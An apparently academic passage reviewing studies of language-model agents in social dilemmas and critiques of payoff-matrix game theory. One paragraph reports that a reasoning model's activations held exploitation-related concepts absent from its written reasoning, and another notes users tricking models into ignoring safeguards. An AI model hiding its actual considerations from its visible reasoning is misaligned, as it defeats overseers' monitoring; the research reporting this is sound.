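At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeds 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated less when called selfish, as one would expect, while the effect nearly vanished for GPT. Qwen and Grok cooperated more as "selfish" agents at every scale. Because the prompt tells a story about an interrogation, the models may have taken a "cooperative" suspect to be one who cooperates with the police, but this would not explain why Claude and Gemini reversed as the numbers grew.

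Han and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the sensitivity to scale, but their design cannot distinguish between them. The story and persona stay the same as the payoffs grow, models may process small decimals differently, companies train their models differently, and models may have learned a distorted version of how people react to stakes.

The first of these could make sensitivity to scale reasonable, because an agent might place a fixed value on cooperating in addition to avoiding penalties. In a single round, cooperating adds 2 to the agent's penalty against a cooperator and 4 against a defector at the original scale, but only 0.02 and 0.04 at the smallest scale. Such an agent should cooperate most when the numbers are smallest, but Grok did the opposite. The cooperative persona should also have increased cooperation most at the smallest scales, but it reduced cooperation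 there.

Comparisons between languages are less reliable because of an error in the templates. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. A model that took this literally would always choose Option B, which gives 10 rather than 6 if the other player chooses A, and 2 rather than 0 if the other player chooses B. Han and colleagues would have counted this as cooperation. They treat the five languages as five different prompts and draw no conclusions about culture. Comparisons across scales within one language remain valid. English was the most sensitive language for four of the five models.

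The same ambiguity affects the three-scale study that preceded this one. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* presents the numbers in the same matrix as gains, with 10 as the temptation to defect, but counts Option A as defection, which is correct only if the numbers are penalties.

Language models can learn to ignore the scale of payoffs. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on newly generated matrices, with equilibria from a solver as the correct answers. When the researchers rescaled the payoffs or added a constant to them, these models' answers hardly changed, with an error below 0.06. But a model that calculates equilibria well may not use the same calculation when it chooses an action in a story.

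### Changing the story and keeping the payoffs

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares a business setting with one in which friends share something, using the same payoffs in both. Across three models and four games, the story about friends raised cooperation by an estimated 31 percentage points, a figure reconstructed from published results and reduced by 30 per cent as a precaution. The payoffs also make "cooperation" harder to interpret. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 5, S = 2, T = 10, P = 3), the two agents earn 12 in total when one exploits the other and only 10 when both cooperate.

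*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a much smaller effect in a public goods game. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 94 per cent of its tokens whether the prompt stated the rules technically or as a narrative. OpenAI's o1-mini, which is trained to reason before answering, contributed somewhat more with the narrative but still tended to defect. The narrative results come from a single run. The two studies are compatible, because calling the other player a friend suggests how much weight to give that player's payoff, which a narrative need not do.

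### Changing the incentives

A model could pass every test of rescaling and rewording by always doing the same thing. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, therefore changed the incentives, using a collective-risk dilemma. Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep their remaining units; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys those units with probability p.

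If each agent contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, it keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each agent keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). The group therefore does better to contribute nothing if p is below one half and to reach the target if p is above one half. At p = 0.1, contributing nothing leaves each agent with 36 on average. When p is 0, contributing reduces the agent's own payoff and helps nobody, so neither caution nor concern for others can justify it.

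The original prompt described a "climate account" that agents paid into and a target the group "must" reach, but it did not state the agent's own goal. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and Grok contributed considerably more. Four models also contributed when there was no risk. Replacing the climate language with neutral wording changed little. Huynh and colleagues then added a sentence telling the agent that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average contribution per agent.

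| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When given a stated goal, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing when there was no risk but still contributed the full share at 10 per cent risk. An agent that strongly disliked risk might do the same. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed a little at low risk and the full share at high risk.

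Misunderstanding the payoffs does not seem to be the whole explanation. In separate calls during games with the original prompt, the researchers asked the models which had the higher average payoff, contributing 2 every round and reaching the target or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed.

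Some contributions were wasteful at any level of risk. When five scripted partners never contributed, the agent could add at most 40 of the 120 units required, so its best response was to contribute nothing. Qwen still contributed about 30 units on average, including 12 after the target had become impossible to reach, and Grok contributed about 31, including 11 after that point. The prompt did not display the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of these contributions.

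One model's habits could also make a mixed group fail. Qwen agents typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which brings a group of six to 108 units, just short of the target. Groups of Qwen agents reached the target in 2 per cent of games across the full range of risks. Groups of Gemini agents always reached it, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in 11 of 30 games.

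### Four ways to make cooperation pay

If an agent defects because defection earns more points, it should cooperate once the rules make cooperation earn more. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *CoopEval* (2026) with six language-model agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They gave the actions anonymous labels and told each agent to maximise its own points. Every combination of agents played every game three times.

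The study used four social dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1.
- The public goods game had three agents and a multiplier of 1.5.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. From a shared price of 5, either seller can earn 6 by switching to 4, and the same reasoning continues down to 2.
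- In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Both receive 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, but the partner receives 20 and the investor nothing if the partner keeps everything.

Without any change to the rules, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though only about 20 per cent in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then tested four mechanisms, which the Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate.

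When the same agents play repeatedly, each round has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another. If both follow grim trigger, each expects a total of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points. An agent that defects from the first round gets 3 points once and 1 in each later round, so it expects 3 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 7.

**Reputation.** Agents meet a new partner each round and can see that partner's recent record. If later partners punish a defector, the totals are again 10 and 7. However, punishing a defector puts a defection on the punisher's own record. One version of the mechanism therefore also let agents see how their partner's previous partners had behaved, which can show that a defection was justified.

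**Mediation.** An agent can let a mediator choose for it. Suppose the mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, but defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The agent's payoffs are then:

| This agent | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the partner delegates.

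**Contracts.** Agents can agree to payments that depend on their actions. Suppose a defector must pay 2 to a partner that cooperates. A lone defector then keeps 3 − 2 = 1 and its partner receives 0 + 2 = 2, so their total is still 3. An agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation is dominant.

The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, the group voted, and the agents then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The table gives average payoffs across all four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

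| Mechanism | All six agents equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to the models that earned more. Selection reduced cooperation in the unmodified games and increased it under the mechanisms. The models did not learn during the simulation. Part of the improvement came from replacing weaker models, such as GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly better.

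An average payoff can also hide an unequal division. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

They prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, though the proof for the simpler version of reputation uses a weaker notion of equilibrium. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theory does not predict which mechanism will work best. Reputation's failure is therefore consistent with the theory, but two results suggest that the models were not following the incentives. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation also worked better when future rounds were less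 likely, although an agent then has less reason to protect its reputation.

### Why do some studies find cooperative models?

Earlier models had a reputation for being forgiving, and some recent models still appear cooperative. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with randomised option labels, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cobben and colleagues also found high cooperation rates for some models in high-stakes scenarios, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. These scenarios describe outcomes in words.

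Several models appear in more than one study, so differences between models cannot fully explain why the studies disagree. The table shows how often these models cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Model | Tewolde and colleagues: one round, told to maximise own points | Cobben and colleagues: one round, high-stakes story | Affonso: ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost never | 75% | |
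| GPT-5.2 | Almost never | 59% | |
| GPT-4o | About half the time | 79% | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Almost never | 18% | 57% |

The stated goal is one likely reason. Tewolde and colleagues told agents to maximise their own points, whereas Affonso's example prompt lists the points without giving a goal. In the collective-risk game, one sentence about the agent's own payoff almost eliminated Claude Haiku's contributions when there was no risk. But a selfish goal does not always produce defection. Han and colleagues told every agent to minimise its own penalty, and the models still cooperated 27 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model and scale. Those agents also had personas and played for ten rounds.

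The number of rounds explains part of the difference for Gemini. If an agent knows that a game has ten rounds and cares only about its own points, it should defect in the tenth, since nobody can punish it afterwards. It should then defect in the ninth as well, because its choice there cannot affect the tenth, and so on back to the first. Gemini 3 Pro's choices fit only the first step of this argument. It cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth. In a single-round game, the only round is also the last, so a model that behaves this way would look cooperative in Affonso's results and selfish in those of Tewolde and colleagues.

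Claude models behaved differently. Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not be reasoning backward from the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5's defections in *CoopEval* suggest that an explicit instruction to maximise points overrides any such value, though the two results come from different versions of Claude.

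Cooperation rates also change sharply from one model version to the next. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48.4 per cent. Many of the models tested were small or inexpensive versions, and stronger ones are now available, including the Claude Opus 5.5 that played Cleanup and Harvest. These results are therefore a poor basis for predicting what the newer models will do.

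To find out how much each difference matters, researchers would need to vary the goal, the number of rounds, the story and the persona one at a time, keeping the model and payoffs the same. Huynh and colleagues did this for the goal and some of the wording, but in a different game.

### How reasoning traces represent the game

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they choose. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) examined how one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, made its choices in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. The prompt listed up to ten recent rounds and stated a 70 per cent chance of another round. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five scripted opponents, one of which cooperated or defected at random.

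To track how the model's answers developed as it reasoned, the researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's strategy and one about which action to take. They also removed individual sentences to see which ones affected what came later.

Usually the model reviewed the history, formed a view of the opponent and calculated its payoffs. Its view of the opponent tended to change before its chosen action did. The table compares its answers before and after reasoning.

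| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of best response, before | Probability of best response, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model rarely identified the random opponent as random, but it usually defected, which is the best response to that opponent anyway. A high score on this game alone would therefore not show that the model had represented its opponent correctly.

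The model's internal activations may also contain considerations that its written reasoning leaves out. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activations make the model likely to produce later. In one game against tit-for-tat, words related to exploitation appeared in the activations 605 tokens (short pieces of text) before the model wrote about being exploited. Across all games, such words appeared in the activations but nowhere in the written reasoning in 74 per cent of rounds. The researchers did not test whether removing these concepts from the activations would change the model's choices, so their role in its decisions remains uncertain.

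Reasoning made the model worse against tit-for-tat. In 95 per cent of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying this opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier in the same trace. As mutual defections filled the history, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible history is the same for both opponents, so the mistake is not always a reasoning error.

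The payoffs still give the model a reason to test its belief. If both agents keep defecting, its expected total is 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.3 points. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and the model starts cooperating, it gets 0 in the next round and 3 in each later round, for an expected total of 0.7 × 3/(1 − 0.7) = 7. If the opponent always defects, the model can cooperate twice and then return to defecting, for an expected total of 1.6. Trying cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat is at least one in three. The model instead kept defecting and became more confident in its belief as the game went on, whether or not the belief was correct.

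## What does a payoff matrix leave out of social interaction?

A payoff matrix leaves out time, how hard an action is to learn, and what the players believe about each other. The language model that mistook tit-for-tat for constant defection did so with every payoff in its prompt. Critics of game theory argue that payoff matrices leave out much more. Defenders usually answer that different payoffs, or a larger matrix, would include whatever is missing.

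### Two equilibria and no way to choose

In this version of Hi-Lo, two agents each choose High or Low without communicating:

| | Column: High | Column: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two agents each choose High or Low, and each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if their choices differ. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are Nash equilibria, even though High seems the obvious choice. This is still true if the agents care about each other. If each adds the partner's payoff to its own, matching on High is worth 4, matching on Low is worth 2, and a mismatch is still worth 0, so Low is still the best response to Low.

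The psychologist Andrew Colman made this game central to his criticism of game theory. In *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* (2003), he argues that the theory cannot explain the choice of High, even if both agents know the payoffs and know that the other is rational. Adapting an argument by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, he reasons that the row agent has a reason to choose High only if it expects the column agent to choose High, and the column agent has a reason to choose High only if it expects the same of the row agent. This reasoning is circular, so it gives neither agent a reason to choose High.

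Colman rejects two obvious ways to justify choosing High. The first is that High's best result is better than Low's and its worst result is no worse. But if the column agent received 3 for choosing Low against High, Low would be dominant for the column agent. The row agent should then choose Low too, yet by this rule it would still choose High. The second is to treat the partner's two actions as equally likely, which makes High worth 1 on average and Low worth 0.5. But if both agents reason this way, both are certain to choose High, which contradicts that assumption.

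Colman suggests instead that people reason differently from the agents of standard game theory. In team reasoning, an agent asks which combination of actions is best for the group and, if there is only one, does its own part without first having to predict what its partner will do. In Stackelberg reasoning, an agent chooses as if its partner would foresee the choice and make the best response, so choosing High yields 2 and choosing Low yields 1. Team reasoning is the more radical idea because it also recommends cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is dominant.

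The journal published Colman's article with replies from other researchers, several of whom thought that preferences could explain the same behaviour. Barclay and Daly object that individuals make the choices, so a person who aims for the best joint payoff simply has an unusual preference. Van Lange and Gallucci point out that people who value their own outcome, their partner's or the sum of both should all prefer that both players choose High. Colman (2003), in *Beyond rationality*, rejects such payoff transformations as inadequate because they show that both agents want to end up at High, but not that either has a reason to choose it. He is right, since the transformed game has the same two equilibria.

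A better reply appeals to the agents' beliefs. If q is the probability that the partner chooses High, then High has an expected payoff of 2q and Low has an expected payoff of 1 − q, so High is better if q is above one third. The philosopher Daniel Hausman suggests that each agent need only begin by believing that its partner is at least as likely to choose High as Low. It can then work out that the partner, who believes the same, will choose High. Colman answers that the agents could just as well begin by believing that Low is at least as likely as High. But that belief is not enough to justify choosing Low, which is the better choice only if it is more than twice as likely as High. An agent that considers the two equally likely should still choose High. The payoffs therefore favour High, although they do not prove that a rational agent must choose it.

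The economist Herbert Gintis defends the simpler assumption that every action is equally likely and describes a game in which it conflicts with team reasoning. Two people each name a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each person wins that many dollars, and if they differ, each loses the larger number of dollars. Team reasoning recommends 10. A person who assumes the partner is equally likely to name any of the ten numbers does best with 2 or 3, and 3 is better if the partner is also choosing between those two. An experiment with this game could show which kind of reasoning people use, but Gintis reports only a computer simulation, in which higher numbers were less likely to emerge.

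The evidence Colman cites does not separate the explanations as well. In one experiment, 100 people played the 12 symmetric two-by-two games without ties. Stackelberg reasoning applies to nine of these, and 78 to 98 per cent of choices in those games agreed with it. As Gintis points out, eliminating dominated actions solves six of the nine, and in the other three anyone who simply aimed for the highest payoff would make the same choice.

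Team reasoning also requires agreement about what is best for the group. Players can easily agree in Hi-Lo, but when three people choose among three options, majority preferences may form a cycle, with one majority preferring x to y, another y to z and a third z to x. Colman acknowledges that this is a problem for his proposal.

### Labels and shared history

The payoffs in Hi-Lo give a weak reason to prefer one match, but that reason disappears if both matches are worth the same. Suppose two people each choose heads or tails and receive 5 each if they match. Swapping the names of the actions leaves the matrix unchanged, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer heads. Yet when Thomas Schelling tried this informally, 86 per cent of people chose heads. At that rate, two people choosing independently would match about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed coins.

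Schelling called an outcome that stands out in this way a focal point. Most people who have to meet a stranger on a given day at an unspecified time choose noon. Colman traces the idea to David Hume, who imagined a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard dividing a bottle of Rhenish, one of Burgundy and one of port. There are 27 ways to assign the bottles, but the obvious one is to give each man the wine of his own country. (Port actually comes from Portugal, as Colman notes.)

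A matrix also leaves out what happened before the game. Vlaev and Chater had people play a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs. People playing the same matrix cooperated more when the other games in the series had payoffs less favourable to cooperation.

Game theorists can reply that labels and history affect what agents expect, and that the matrix determines the best response given those expectations. A person who knows that 86 per cent of people choose heads can expect 4.30 from heads and 0.70 from tails. This is a good reply, but the 86 per cent has to come from outside the matrix, from experience with a particular group of people. A different group, or a group of machines, may find another choice obvious.

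*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It measured how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. When told simply to pick an answer, models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture.

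More reasoning did not improve coordination. The model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on a shuffled list. Asking models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their coordination to the human level or above.

Aharon and colleagues also used a game with a large matrix but an easily seen solution. Two players each assign every disk on a nine-by-nine board to themselves or the other player. If they agree about a disk, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. With five disks, each player has 32 possible assignments, so the matrix has 1,024 cells, and each of the 32 ways to divide the disks is an equilibrium. The matrix leaves out the disks' positions, but a player who looks at the board can assign each disk to the closer player. When GPT-oss-120B played against recorded human choices,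 it did about as well as a program that followed this rule.

### Payoffs that depend on expectations

In the games discussed so far, expectations affect what an agent should do but not what each outcome is worth. In psychological games, which Geanakoplos and colleagues introduced in 1989, expectations affect both.

Suppose a proposer divides 10 dollars by offering the responder either 5 or 1. The responder always accepts 5. It may reject 1, in which case both get nothing. If the responder accepts less than it expected, hurt pride lowers its payoff by half the shortfall.

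| What the responder expected | Payoff for accepting 1 | Payoff for rejecting 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Accept |
| 5 | 1 − ½ × 4 = −1 | 0 | Reject |

The responder's payoff for accepting 1 therefore depends on what it expected, even though the actions and the money are the same in both rows. Either expectation can also be self-fulfilling. If the responder expects 1 and would accept it, the proposer does best to offer 1 and keep 9. If the responder expects 5 and would reject 1, the proposer does best to offer 5, since offering 1 would leave it with nothing. Both cases are psychological Nash equilibria, in which every agent plays a best response given its beliefs and those beliefs are correct.

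The economist Matthew Rabin used psychological games to model kindness. In a simplified version that Colman describes, an agent adds a share of its partner's payoff to its own if the partner acts kindly, and subtracts that share if the partner acts unkindly. If the share is one half, the standard Prisoner's Dilemma changes as follows:

| Partner's action | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 | 4 + ½ × 0 = 4 |
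| Defects | 0 − ½ × 4 = −2 | 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 |

The result is a Stag Hunt, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If the agents instead put a constant weight of one half on each other's payoffs, cooperation would be dominant. Carpenter and Matthews emphasise in *Beliefs, intentions, and evolution* that, for this reason, Rabin's model is not equivalent to altruism.

The simplified version still fits into an ordinary matrix because it treats every act of cooperation as kind. That assumption fails when people care about why their partner acted. Carpenter and Matthews describe an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which one person could give money to another or take money away, and the second could then do the same. Second movers tended to reward giving and retaliate against taking. When chance determined the first person's action, this pattern collapsed, although the sums of money were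 the same. A matrix of money payoffs cannot explain the difference, and neither can a constant weight on the other person's money.

Carpenter and Matthews conclude that beliefs matter, but that a rational-choice model remains useful once it includes them. A researcher could, for instance, write a separate matrix for each expectation, but must then find out which matrix applies, perhaps by asking responders what they expect before they see the offer. This makes the model easier to test, because it predicts that responders who expected 5 will reject an offer of 1 more often than those who expected 1.

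The objection is weak for most reinforcement learners. Their reward depends on the state of the environment and the agents' actions, so an expectation cannot change it unless the designer writes that into the code.

### Doing what is appropriate

People often do what others expect of someone in their position without working out what they would gain. Leibo, who had used payoff matrices to study learning agents in 2017, later helped develop a theory based on this observation. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose that human decision-making works much like a language model. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, develop the theory as an alternative to models in which people maximise a payoff. In outline, a person decides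 as follows:

1. The person observes a situation.
2. Relevant memories and thoughts join the observation in a temporary store called the global workspace.
3. A network in the brain, which works like a language model, predicts what such a person would do next, and the person does it.
4. The episode becomes a new memory.

For example, suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The model produces these continuations without assigning a number to either fruit.

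Leibo and colleagues propose that in many situations people in effect ask three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? People can also list their options, predict the consequences and choose the best. Leibo and colleagues treat this calculation as a norm that people learn and that economists and engineers enforce on one another. They define a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through customary patterns of approval and disapproval. People can state some norms as rules, but they follow others, such as how close to stand to someone, without being able to say exactly what they are.

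Game theorists can include disapproval in the payoffs. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is still dominant if disapproval lowers a defector's payoff by 0.9, but cooperation is dominant if it lowers it by 1.1. Leibo and colleagues object that small changes in such numbers can transform the results, yet modellers usually have little basis for choosing them.

Adding disapproval to the matrix also raises the question of why anyone bothers to disapprove. Colman raises the same question about punishment, which takes effort and invites retaliation. If people punish defectors only to avoid punishment themselves, someone must punish those who fail to punish, and so on without end. In the theory of appropriateness, patterns of disapproval are conventions that people continue because of precedent.

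Leibo and colleagues cite a study of Hadza bow makers as evidence that skilled behaviour need not involve calculation. These experts did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most explained their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This is evidence against the idea that they calculate the best design, but not against Samuelson's definition of utility, which is not a claim about how people think.

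In the 2024 version, Leibo and colleagues also discuss the alignment of generative AI, which researchers usually describe as making a system pursue the goals of its user or of society. They argue that societies do not depend on shared goals, because people who disagree can live together if they have ways to resolve conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. They argue that AI systems should likewise suit their setting, so a comedy-writing assistant may say things that a customer-service assistant should not.

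Leibo and colleagues also argue that language models already have much of the common sense this requires. In 2016, safety researchers considered it hard to specify a reward function that would make a cleaning robot throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Today a designer can tell a robot based on a language model to behave as a human cleaner would. Leibo and colleagues expect such systems to fail mainly by forgetting their role, as when a user tricks one into ignoring its safeguards.

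This argument depends on how developers train AI systems. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most powerful systems had learned by imitating human language rather than through reinforcement learning. Developers now also train language models with numerical rewards, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* found that this made several models act greedily in social dilemmas. A model trained this way might be able to identify the appropriate action and still take the one that earned the most reward in training.

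A common objection to the theory as an account of people is that people respond to incentives. Leibo and colleagues agree that they do, but argue that pattern completion can explain this too. If a person's global workspace contains the goal of maximising profits, the likely continuation is an action that business culture associates with profit. They conclude that their theory is simpler because it needs only one mechanism, while rational-choice theories need both a drive to maximise utility and a utility function for every context.

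The claim of simplicity is doubtful. The theory replaces the utility function with a network containing everything a person has absorbed from their culture, which is much harder to specify than four payoffs. It also starts with people who already have a culture, so it explains less about how norms first arose. Game theorists can explain some arbitrary conventions, such as driving on the left or the right, as one of several possible equilibria.

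Almost any action could also count as what such a person does in such a situation, just as one can construct an effective matrix to fit any choice. To test the theory, researchers would have to specify the network and the person's memories in advance. They could then change only the payoffs, by enough to change the best response. An agent that calculates should change its action, whereas one that follows a norm might not. Language models' sensitivity to wording is consistent with following a norm, but it could also result from misreading the payoffs.

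### New options, partners and rules

A payoff matrix specifies in advance who takes part, what they can do and what results. The economist Hans Haller notes that the analysis of a game presumes that the players are committed to participate. In ordinary life they can often leave. Suppose either agent in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma can leave, and both receive 2 if either does. An agent that expects its partner to defect would then leave and get 2 rather than defect and get 1, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium, because an agent can get 4 by defecting against a cooperator. But each agent can now guarantee itself 2 by leaving, although none of the original four cells has changed.

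People can also talk. The anthropologist Michael Alvard complains that experimenters routinely forbid talking because it would solve many games too easily. He compares this ban to making athletes compete with their legs shackled. In Hi-Lo, an agent that announces High has every reason to choose it, so its partner can believe the announcement.

But talking does not always help. Colman discusses a Stag Hunt in which mutual cooperation pays 9 each and mutual defection 7, while a lone defector gets 8 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent that plans to defect gets 8 instead of 7 if its partner cooperates, so it has a reason to promise cooperation whatever it intends to do. Its promise is therefore no evidence of its plans. Without such evidence, the partner still has to judge how likely the agent is to cooperate, and cooperating is better only if that probability is more than seven-eighths.

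Agents may also change the rules. Laws come with rules for amending them, and informal norms can change without any formal decision. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Centola and colleagues in which a minority kept to its own convention, and the rest of the group adopted it once the minority reached about a quarter of the group. Language-model agents in *CoopEval* wrote contracts that turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game where cooperation was the dominant strategy, although the researchers had decided beforehand to allow contracts.

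The environment can change as well as the rules. In *Beyond the matrix*, Hertz, Köster and colleagues study social-ecological systems, in which people's collective actions change the environment, which in turn shapes what people experience and do. They describe current research methods as lean, with discrete actions and outcomes and little scope for varying the environment.

New options are the hardest to represent in a payoff matrix. Suppose a warehouse robot discovers that it can open a heavy crate and carry the contents away piece by piece. Its designer's matrix had no row for this action. Wagner's robot could add an action to its model of a partner, but only after the partner had taken it.

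### What a larger game costs

Game theorists can answer all these objections by adding to the game. If agents can leave, send messages, vote on rules or feel resentment, the model can include actions and payoffs for each. Haller mentions one version of this reply, slightly mockingly named the "neoclassical repair kit", in which the analyst replaces monetary payoffs with suitable utilities. A larger game can represent any finite set of options and rules that we can list, but enlarging the game has drawbacks.

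One drawback of adding stages to a payoff matrix is that each stage enlarges it as much as another round of play would. If each agent sends the other one of two messages before a Prisoner's Dilemma, the matrix has 1,024 cells. If the agents also vote beforehand on whether to fine defectors, and each sees how the other voted, the matrix has about 4.4 trillion cells. A game tree for the version with voting has only 64 endings and 128 payoffs.

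Even with a tree, someone must still find those 128 payoffs, including how much a fine or a broken promise matters to each agent. Standard game theory also assumes that the agents know the whole game and know that the others know it. This assumption fails when one robot has discovered how to open crates and the other has not. We could add an action called "try something new", but we could not assign it a payoff without knowing what the new thing was. Analysts can easily add the right action after seeing it, but by then it no longer helps them predict anything.

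The larger game may also be harder to test. Many people cooperate in experiments with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are in money. Hausman argues that they may not be playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, because we cannot know which game people are playing without knowing their preferences. This is a fair point about the experiments, but if we infer those preferences from the same choices, they would fit any behaviour. Haller describes a similar trade-off, in which less demanding theories explain more of what people do but predict it less precisely.

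Two different additions to a payoff matrix can explain the same behaviour, as in an experiment by DeBruine that Hancock and DeBruine describe. The first player could either take 3 dollars for each player or trust the second player, who then either kept 5 dollars and gave the first player 2, or gave each player 4. First players were more likely to trust when the researcher had altered the second player's photograph to look like them. One explanation is that they cared about the payoff of someone who might be a relative. If the second player is equally likely to make either choice, trusting is worth 3 on average to a selfish first player, the same as not trusting. For a first player who gives the other's payoff half the weight of their own, trusting is worth 5.25 and not trusting 4.50. The other explanation is that the resemblance made the second player seem more likely to share. Even a selfish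 first player should trust if they think the chance of sharing is above 50 per cent.

The results fit both explanations, and adding both to the model would not determine which is right. A different experiment could help by looking at second players, who make the last decision and so do not need to trust anyone. If they also shared more often with people who looked like them, concern would be the better explanation.
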